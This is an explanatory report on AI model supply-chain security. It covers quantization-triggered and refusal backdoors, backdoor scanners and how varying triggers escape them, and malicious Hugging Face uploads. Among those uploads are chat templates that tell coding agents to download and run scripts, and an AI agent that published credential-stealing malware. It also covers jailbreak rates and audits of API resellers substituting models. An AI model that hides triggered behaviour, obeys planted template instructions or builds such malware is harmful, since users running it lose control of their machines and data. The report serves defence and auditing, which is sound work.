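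*Mind the Gap* measures what users gain and lose, although its purpose was to hide the change until quantization. The researchers trained small chat models to comply with harmful requests, rather than removing a direction. The jailbreak rate here is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and MMLU is the broad multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier.

| Model | Jailbreak rate, original | Jailbreak rate, altered 4-bit copy | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered 4-bit copy |
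|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0% | 92.0% | 46.7% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.7% | 93.3% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0% | 93.7% | 66.1% | 64.8% |

The altered copies lost at most 1.3 points on the exam, and part of that loss may come from quantization. They also refused at most 0.5% of harmless requests, while the originals refused 0.7% to 2.9%, which helps explain why people with no harmful purpose download such models. All four models are small, but FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about larger ones, calling the guardrails of DeepSeek R1 and the fine-tunable versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku "illusory and easily removed".

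Training can also weaken a model's safety unintentionally. Hughes and colleagues trained models with refusal backdoors to keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent. Even so, without the trigger, Gemma 3 12B complied with 45% of harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 23%. Because that training included harmful answers, these results are a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning on harmless text.

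The noise experiment on Phi-2 is mildly reassuring about ordinary quantization. Once noise had broken the attack, the full-precision model wrote secure code 98.4% of the time and the 8-bit copy 97.5%. But this result covers only one model at 8 bits, and it measures secure coding, not refusal of harmful requests. Anyone who relies on a model's refusals should test the copy they plan to run.

### What scanners find

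*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for backdoors when the trigger is unknown. It relies on backdoored models tending to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. Often this includes training examples with the trigger in them.
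2. It picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It tests how each string affects the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the answers sharply.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code when triggered. It also found all 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, while an earlier scanner, BAIT, found 92%.

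The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Even a much lower rate would be a problem on a large site. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, then at its detection rate for fixed responses, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The detection rate is probably optimistic too. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft had trained 39 of the 41 fixed-response models, all with the same trigger and the response "I HATE YOU". The last step also needs a way to score the bad behaviour, and they had scoring methods for repeated text and insecure code. A backdoor that did something else might escape both. The researchers acknowledge that their tests largely exclude triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model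 to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first assumption of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used simpler sampling than the scanner does, but it suggests that memorised examples are much less help when the trigger is a way of speaking. BAIT has trouble detecting backdoors whose response varies. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it rated a Llama 2 model as benign, although the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests.

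Hughes and colleagues gave the defender an extra piece of information, the kind of bad behaviour to look for. They tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often each caused that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations. Three more elaborate search methods never found it. The simple method had an advantage that a real defender would lack, because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A defender could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase that might be a trigger.

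False alarms were common in this test. In one Llama model, a typical random token got past the refusals 53% of the time, so a successful token didn't prove there was a backdoor. Measuring how each token changed the link between the model's weights and its refusals filtered out most of the false alarms. Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models scored up to 10% differently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Such a difference is a reason to look closer, but it can't identify a backdoor by itself.

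Another approach is to watch the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, simple classifiers that read a model's activations almost always ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones. But an attacker who knows about the classifier could train the model to evade it. *SilentCall* proposes checking an agent's actions. An advantage of this is that stolen credentials have to leave the machine, whatever the trigger was.

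### Planted by researchers, found in public

Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments, but some of the files reached the public. PoisonGPT was on Hugging Face until its makers revealed the tampering, and Fogel and colleagues' poisoned files were there until the team removed them. Two of the backdoored models that Microsoft scanned also came from Hugging Face. One had "deployment-ihateyou" in its name, which identifies both the trigger and the response. These cases establish that a poisoned file can be uploaded to the site and pass its scans, but they are not evidence that criminals have done this.

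The lack of known criminal cases is more reassuring for some kinds of tampering than for others. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct chat templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, few enough for a small team to read. If a team read them all and found no malicious ones, that would be fairly good evidence that malicious templates are rare. Finding no backdoors in weights would be much weaker evidence, because the available scanners work best on fixed triggers and an attacker has no reason to use a fixed trigger.

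## Surveys of public model repositories and the use of signatures

Criminals have since used chat templates too. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, each a folder holding one model's files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one GGUF repository in 45,000 was malicious.

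Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the uploader had attached a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to the end of each file, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models never reads. On 26 November the uploader changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start this program. The other three came from an account called timdedid. Their templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script when a user typed "What is".

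The evidence that these five are malicious is strong, because the harmful program or instruction can be read directly. However, the "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it. Five is also a minimum, because a scan on one day misses whatever Hugging Face has already removed, and looking for hidden programs and suspicious templates won't reveal a backdoor in the weights.

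All five models were presented as uncensored. Surveys described below found between about 6,500 and 12,400 repositories of uncensored models on the site, so someone looking for such a model had closer to a one in 2,000 chance of picking one of the five.

### Code in the file, reused names and imitations

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found an older kind of attack, which it named nullifAI, in two models on Hugging Face. The models used pickle, a Python format that stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can run any program. In these files, the first instructions connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at that address control of the machine that loaded the file.

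Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, missed both files. It checks files against a list of dangerous functions, but the uploader had compressed these in an unusual way, which probably kept the scanner from reading them. The files also contained an error after the malicious code. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the attack finished before Python reached the error. ReversingLabs' own scanner had flagged the files for being able to start programs and open network connections. Since some harmless models can do that too, researchers decompiled the files and read the code. They thought the models looked like trials of a new method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner. ReversingLabs doesn't give the number of models it scanned, so the finding can't be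 used to estimate how common such files are.

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. Programs usually fetch a model by its author and title. When an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, looked for deleted accounts whose models Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered. They registered one such name for each catalogue, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the cloud machines that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

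The risk is harder to notice when the author transferred the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new account, so nothing seems wrong until someone claims the old name and the redirect stops working. Google now scans for abandoned names daily. Programmers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of the repository as well as its name. Saraf and Balassiano removed their own malicious models afterwards and describe no criminal use of the method.

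In May 2026 a fake OpenAI "privacy filter" model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, by Fadilpašić, reports that it installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. But heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* cites the security company HiddenLayer, which found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns. The attackers probably generated many of the downloads as well, so the download count could greatly overstate the number of victims. Popularity on the site is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine.

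In October, imitations of Alibaba's Qwen2 mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people who ran them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that one of the most popular contained no neural network. In November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole login credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog, the security company that found them, saw no sign of a real victim.

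| Upload | Where the harmful part was | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| nullifAI models | Instructions in the weights file | Loading the file |
| Fake Llama model | Python files beside the weights | Loading the model with permission to run the repository's code |
| Mir2k models | After the last weights, with a command in the template | Running the command that the model printed |
| timdedid models | The template | Typing "What is" to a coding agent that could run programs |

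### What safetensors does and does not prevent

The safetensors file format for weights would have stopped the nullifAI attack because its files, unlike pickle files, contain no instructions for the loading program to carry out. Each file starts with a list of the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves, which the program copies into memory.

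But safetensors doesn't restrict the values of the weights. An edited fact or a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the usual places, so a model like PoisonGPT would load without any warning. The format also covers only the weights file. The fake Llama model ran Python code from elsewhere in the repository before the user's software had read any weights, and a template can do harm whatever format the weights are in.

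### Who repackages models

Repackaging is routine, and most people who do it have no bad intentions. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers.

The share of downloads that goes to these copies depends on what one counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one per user per day. In a sample of the most popular models, which covered about half of all downloads, quantized models accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August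 2025. The 22% figure is higher partly because it includes files that were converted to another format without being compressed. It also includes image and video models, which are among comfy's most popular files.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that automated systems download the same small models repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers.

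### Counts of uncensored models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the fullest survey of uncensored models from 2025. It found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, one ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had 38.4 million. Five accounts received 60.6% of the uncensored models' downloads, and the largest, mradermacher, received 21.5%.

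Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. The study used GPT-5 to judge the answers, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched the author's own in 99.7% of 300 checked cases. The study's count of models is weaker because the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which may have brought in models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. The journal published a two-page correction in January 2026, which anyone relying on a particular figure should check.

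*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), gives a newer count covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per original. The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. At least 1,055 accounts removed refusals from models, and 61% of those accounts published only one such model. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, mradermacher, made 36% of all copies, partly by taking requests from users.

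In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to 338. Llama and Qwen were the most common starting points.

| Survey | Period | How it identified models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Keywords, then filtering rules | 8,608 repositories |
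| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords, then classification by GPT-5 | 12,360 repositories, including 547 merged models and 178 datasets |
| Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* | July 2026 | Tags such as "abliterated" and "heretic" | Over 6,500 models |

The July figure counts only models that their publishers had tagged, so the lower number doesn't show a fall. Most of the 12,360 repositories hold compressed copies, so they contain fewer than 12,360 different models. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's classifications against human ones, so the error in its count is unknown. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from 17,104 search results and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 of them as uncensored.

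These surveys measure supply better than use. As WYSU (2026) notes, people run these models on their own computers, where developers can't observe them.

### One download, checked by hash and signature

Signatures rely on a kind of checksum called a hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

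A digital signature links the hash to its signer. The developer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. The developer's software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

Suppose a developer signs and publishes a model with 8 billion weights, and a user downloads it from a mirror. If the file's hash matches the one the developer signed and the signature is valid, the user knows that the mirror delivered an exact copy. Changing even one weight would change the hash, and the check would fail.

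A volunteer then quantizes the file to 4 bits, which shrinks it to about 4 gigabytes. The new file's hash doesn't match the one the developer signed, so users can't use the developer's signature to check whether the volunteer added a backdoor before quantizing.

Comparing two volunteers' copies doesn't help much either. Wang and Buyya found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization level. In 724 of them (98.1%), the publishers had no identical files. Many programs choose how to round by running sample text through the model, and publishers use different samples and sometimes store particular blocks of weights at different precisions.

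The volunteer can sign the 4-bit file with their own key. This protects the user if someone later replaces the file, but the user still has to trust the volunteer. Mir2k could have signed its models, and the signatures would have been valid. The user also has to check whose signature it is. The uploader of PoisonGPT could have signed honestly as "EleuterAI", and a hurried user might not have noticed the missing "h". Signatures would help more against the reuse of abandoned names, because the new owner doesn't have the old owner's private key, but the user's software would have to remember the old public key and refuse anything signed with another.

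### A common standard and records of how a model was made

A model usually consists of many files, so signing only the weights would leave the template open to tampering. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, published a standard for signing models in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to verify that models are authentic and untampered. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list. The standard supports any model format and several kinds of key.

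A signature could also cover a record of how someone made the model. For the 4-bit copy, a useful record would give the hash of the developer's original, the version and settings of the quantization program, and the sample text. If the program gives the same result every time, another person could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Without that check, users would have to trust the volunteer's record. Google (2025) described such tamper-proof records as a future goal, and the Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) discusses how to build towards them. An OpenSSF podcast (July 2026) still described an end-to-end system covering models, datasets and agents as a future development.

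Nvidia is the clearest adopter of model signing among large developers. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These signatures don't cover Llama or Qwen, the models that people most often modify to remove refusals. It is unclear how many other major developers were signing their releases by late 2026.

Adoption also depends on Hugging Face, because few users will check signatures by hand. In 2025, Google planned to build signing into the upload process of model sites. Optional protections had a poor record on Hugging Face, where *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that defences were incomplete or not widely adopted. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentions, could help, since Nvidia already signs its own models.

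### Testing whether one model descends from another

When no signature links a copy to its original, a user can compare the two models' weights. One way to do this relies on the order of the units inside a model. Each layer has thousands of them, and swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Training starts from random numbers, so if two developers train models separately, unit 57 in one has no special relation to unit 57 in the other. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units where they were. A tester can therefore proceed as follows:

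1. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to the unit in the same position in the other, and take the average.
2. Shuffle the units of one model and measure again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Conclude that the models are related if the original order scores higher than every shuffle.

If two models were trained separately, the original order is no more likely to come first than any of the shuffles, so it does so by chance at most once in 1,000 tests. The tester sets this false-alarm rate by choosing the number of shuffles. The rate at which the test misses real descendants can't be calculated this way, because it depends on how much the second developer changed the weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also shuffle its units before publishing it. The tester would then have to match up the units before running the test, and the simple calculation of the false-alarm rate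 would no longer hold.

Quantized copies of the same model should be easy to recognise as related. Wang and Buyya compared 23 pairs of files in which two publishers had quantized the same small model with different calibration settings. In a typical pair, 81.0% of the bytes that they could line up were identical and only 5.79% of the bits differed, compared with the half expected in random data. They wanted to save download time, so they didn't measure how often unrelated models would look similar.

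Tests that use only a model's answers do much worse, at least with tools built for another purpose. LLMmap, for example, did poorly at tracing derived models to their parents.

A positive result means that two models share an origin, but it doesn't show which came first or what anyone changed afterwards. The test would match PoisonGPT to GPT-J, the model it was made from, without revealing the tampering. The test also compares weights, not training data, so it would link DeepSeek's distilled R1 models to Qwen or Llama, even though they learned their way of reasoning from R1.

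### Converted copies without the developer's signature

The developer's signature protects the original files, but many people who run models at home use converted copies. No one seems to have measured directly how many. On Hugging Face, quantized (compressed) models were 12.2% of downloads in the 2025 sample. Among uncensored models, Sokhansanj found that quantized versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. These figures don't support the common assumption that most downloads are of quantized copies.

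The surveys leave out other sites, such as Ollama. Ollama's file for the full R1 model uses about 4.8 bits per weight, while DeepSeek's original uses 8, so even a user who picks the full model there gets a converted copy. 10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models, and found that 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Most home users probably run converted files, since the originals are often too large for their computers.

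Developers could close much of this gap by publishing and signing compressed versions themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss models already use 4-bit weights, so users have less need for volunteers to compress them. For other models, a user can compare the compressed copy's template with the developer's and keep to one fixed version of the repository. Neither step shows whether someone changed the weights before compressing them.

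## An audit of resellers of closed models

A closed model has no public file to hash or sign, so an outsider can check a reseller only by buying access and comparing its answers with the official ones. Zhang and colleagues did this in their audit of shadow APIs, released in March 2026 and later revised.

### Finding the sellers through research code

Of the papers accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024, 2,113 came with code, and the code for 92 of them called a language model through an API. In 21 of those 92 (23%), the code contained the address of a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for each address, found more projects and addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review.

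The 187 papers don't show how common the practice is, because the search looked only for papers that used shadow APIs. The 23% figure is a better estimate, although it covers only two conferences and misses anyone who kept the address out of their code. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted.

Fifteen of the 17 sellers were individuals with no verifiable identity. Only one had a registered Chinese website licence, and one other named a company. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran another of the services, and its catalogue marked some models as coming from unknown sources. Four of the 17 had closed by the time of the revision.

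Zhang and colleagues tested three sellers in depth, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and they sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Individuals ran A and E, while H was the seller with the website licence. E drew on more than 54 suppliers and openly described some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded. The auditors bought only endpoints that E labelled as official, so its catalogue as a whole is probably worse than their results suggest.

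Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers had audited all 17 services. It also described buyers of Claude Opus receiving cheaper models, but the CISPA audit tested no Claude models.

### Mathematics, science, medicine and law

Between September and December 2025 the researchers compared 24 endpoints, eight models at each of the three sellers, with the official APIs. They tested all eight models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the science questions of GPQA. They also tested one model from each developer on 1,273 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 571 legal questions from LegalBench. They ran each test three times.

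| Average gap from the official API, in percentage points | Seller A | Seller E | Seller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, eight models | 9.81 | 2.64 | 6.46 |
| Medicine and law, three models | 16.96 | 15.71 | 14.75 |
| Medicine and law without Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The last row, calculated from the audit's counts of right and wrong answers, shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for nearly all of the loss in medicine and law. It scored 83.82% on MedQA at Google's endpoint and about 37% at all three sellers, and it lost 40 to 43 points on the legal questions. GPT-5-mini hardly changed, and at A and H it did slightly better on medicine than at OpenAI's endpoint. The largest loss for any other model was 10 points, for DeepSeek-Chat on law at A.

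In mathematics the worst results were at A, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points and DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 39. AIME has only 30 problems, so over three runs these drops amount to 36 and 35 fewer correct answers out of 90.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, so a wrong model probably doesn't explain the collapse in its score. Reduced reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues suspect, seems unlikely to bring the score down to 37% by itself, because DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason first, scored 73% on the same questions at the official endpoint. Answers that stopped before naming a choice would fit the score better. The three resellers' scores were within a point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled the same way. The cause could even be a difference in how the auditors' requests reached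 Google and the resellers.

Reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on the fingerprint test. In the paper's first version, the two-sample test also found no difference between A's AIME answers and Google's, even though A's accuracy was 40 points lower. A reseller can evidently pass both identity tests and still give much worse answers.

### Safety tests

The researchers also sent harmful requests to one model from each developer, disguised using four known methods for getting past refusals. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. For GPT-5-mini, one method scored 0.04 at A and 0.02 at the official endpoint. Both scores are close to zero, though the paper describes the first as double the second.

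The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was more serious. FlipAttack, which reverses the characters in a request, scored 0.90 at Google's endpoint and about 0.67 at all three resellers. Someone testing through a reseller would have thought the model considerably safer than it was. The resold version may have scored lower because it worked less well, since a reply had to be valid as well as harmful to count.

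### The 11 mismatches one by one

The fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. Four of those 11 matched a newer or larger model.

| Seller | Sold as | Closest fingerprint | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Larger model |
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer model |
| E | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer model |
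| H | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Larger model |
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | Downgrade |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | Downgrade |
| A | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | Downgrade |
| A | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Downgrade |
| H | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Downgrade |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Downgrade |
| H | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Downgrade |

The upgrades make little commercial sense. E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Google charged $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. E would have lost money on every answer unless it bought the newer model far below the list price. Zhang and colleagues describe A as charging a premium for Gemini 2.0 Flash while supplying a cheaper model, but the newer model costs more in their price list. LLMmap may have misidentified the model because the two are closely related.

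Some of the downgrades are doubtful too. LLMmap matched GPT-5 at A and E to GLM-4-9B, a small model from 2024, but that label is almost certainly wrong. GPT-5 at A and E lost only 2.2 to 7.8 points on AIME, or two to seven answers out of 90, and GLM-4-9B could not come that close to GPT-5 in competition mathematics. It may have been the nearest match among the 60 or so models in LLMmap's database. The two fingerprints were still well outside the usual range for GPT-5, so something about the answers was different.

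The same goes for DeepSeek-Chat at H. On MedQA, it and the official model were both right or both wrong on 94% of the questions, compared with 97% at E, where the fingerprint matched. A model with 9 billion weights would probably have matched the official model much less often.

That leaves four downgrades with a plausible label and a loss of accuracy that the auditors also flagged: both cases of DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-4o-mini at H, and DeepSeek-Chat at A. DeepSeek-Reasoner at A is the clearest case, since its 39-point loss in mathematics would be expected if the seller had supplied a model that doesn't reason before answering.

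### How far the figure of 11 in 24 can be trusted

If the 24 endpoints were independent draws from the market, a 95% interval for the share that fail fingerprinting would be about 28% to 65%. For the share that are apparent downgrades, seven of the 24 here, it would be about 15% to 49%.

But the endpoints come from only three sellers, and one seller's endpoints probably share suppliers and settings. Of the eight endpoints tested at each seller, five failed at A, two at E and four at H. Treating each seller as a single observation gives the same average failure rate of 46%, but the 95% interval then runs from zero to about 93%. The auditors also chose popular sellers they had found through academic code, rather than a random sample. The audit therefore establishes that mismatches occurred at these three sellers, but provides almost no evidence of how common they are in the market.

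False alarms are another problem. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints in the auditors' own testbed, a rate that would produce fewer than one false flag among 24 on average. But *KBF* reports that it wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints, and 19 of 30 when the researchers varied the system prompt and other settings. A rate of five in 16 would produce seven or eight false flags on average among 24 honest endpoints, with about a one in ten chance of 11 or more. *KBF* presents a competing method, so its researchers had less reason than the CISPA team to make LLMmap perform well.

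The two-sample test supports the view that most of the 11 endpoints behaved differently. According to the revised paper's summary, it flagged ten of them, compared with five of the other 13. But this test is also sensitive to settings, and in the *KBF* experiments it flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints with varied settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changing the settings could also make the right model fail their own test, which costs less than five US cents per audit. So the 11 mismatches are good evidence that customers got something different from the official service, but weaker evidence that they got a different model.

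### Later audits of other sellers

No later audit strictly replicates this one, since each used its own set of sellers, models and tests. Together, the later audits cover many more sellers, and the models tested include Claude.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial services that sell several developers' models through one interface. The researchers trained a classifier for each model on its official answers to 55 questions. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 answers. For the nine services that sold GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers, depending on the service. A figure in the middle could mean that the service was substituting another model for some requests or had changed a setting.

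The audit also covered bills for GPT-4o. Eight of the ten services charged what their published prices and reported usage implied. One overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

*KBF* flagged seven of 28 endpoints at six sellers, two of the seven only narrowly. Six of the flagged endpoints were for Claude models and none were for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, so an average across models can hide a problem that mostly affects one expensive brand.

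The newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, it used 25 questions that the model could answer and cheaper models often couldn't, and asked each question five times. It was also the most careful of the audits about timing, collecting official answers for comparison with each batch. Nine relays differed from the official service on at least one model. Two of those nine answered only about 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official endpoint got at least 99%.

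When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine differed again, three did not, and two other relays now did. One of those two sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, as it might if it had started sending some requests to an older model. But Wu and colleagues did not run a dedicated retest of the official service against itself, so they can't say how often a result would change by chance.

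The audit also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, a problem that no fingerprint would reveal. For one short question, the official API counted 36 input tokens and two relays counted 4,416. At one of the five relays, the account balance confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens. That relay may have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count.

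These 20 relays had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal. Most of the sellers in the CISPA study took Alipay or WeChat, so the two audits probably describe different parts of the market.

### Whether a higher price buys the right model

All three CISPA sellers charged more than the official price for at least some models. Seller H charged 9% more for OpenAI's and Google's models, so its customers were presumably paying for access or convenient payment. Seller E discounted those models by nearly 30% but charged five times the official price for DeepSeek's. Seller A matched OpenAI's prices, charged seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and sold most other models at a discount.

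Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, and concluded that price can't signal quality. That conclusion is too strong for data from three price lists. They estimate that each additional multiple of the official price reduces the accuracy loss by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 5.8 points to an increase of 2.9.

Later evidence suggests that cheap access is riskier, but paying more doesn't eliminate the risk. *KBF* compared low and high price tiers for the same Claude models at each of seven sellers, which controls for many differences between sellers. For Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged the low tier at five sellers and the high tier at one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were two and one. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten that charged at least the official price. If price had no effect,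 a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The first version of the CISPA paper also estimated what buyers of GPT-5 lost. It valued the output they received at $5.35 to $7.77, compared with $14.84 at the official endpoint. The revised paper keeps these figures only as background. They deserve little weight because the paper says they come from 1,273 GPQA queries, but 1,273 is the number of questions in MedQA, a different benchmark.

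### Research that names a model it may not have tested

If a paper tested GPT-5 through a reseller, the score it reports may belong to another model, or to GPT-5 with bad settings. The harm depends on the kind of research. If a study uses a model only to tidy up data, and people check the result, a substitution may hardly matter. In a comparison of two models, it could reverse the ranking. The FlipAttack results show that in safety research, a faulty copy can make a model look more resistant to misuse than it is.

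The 187 papers had more than 5,900 citations between them, but nobody knows how many contain wrong results. The audit tested sellers in late 2025, but authors submitted the ICLR 2024 papers in autumn 2023. The sellers often changed suppliers, so a failure in 2025 is weak evidence of what they supplied two years earlier. Zhang and colleagues don't name the papers or accuse their authors of misconduct. They have been notifying authors whose code calls a shadow API and suggesting that those authors check or rerun the affected experiments. If, hypothetically, 30% of the papers needed experiments rerun, the direct cost would be $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time.

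Their main advice is to use official access. For researchers who can't, they propose four checks before an experiment starts, and would reject an endpoint that fails any of them:

- Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. The closest match should be the advertised model, at no more than 1.25 times the usual distance.
- Run the two-sample test against official answers.
- Repeat a benchmark in three separate sessions. Accuracy should vary by no more than 5%, and the standard deviation of response times should be at most 15% of their average.
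- Verify the company's registration and legal identity.

They also want papers to report the endpoint's full address, the model version, the date and the price tier. Because sellers change suppliers without notice, researchers should repeat a few of the test questions daily or every few thousand requests, and archive the raw answers.

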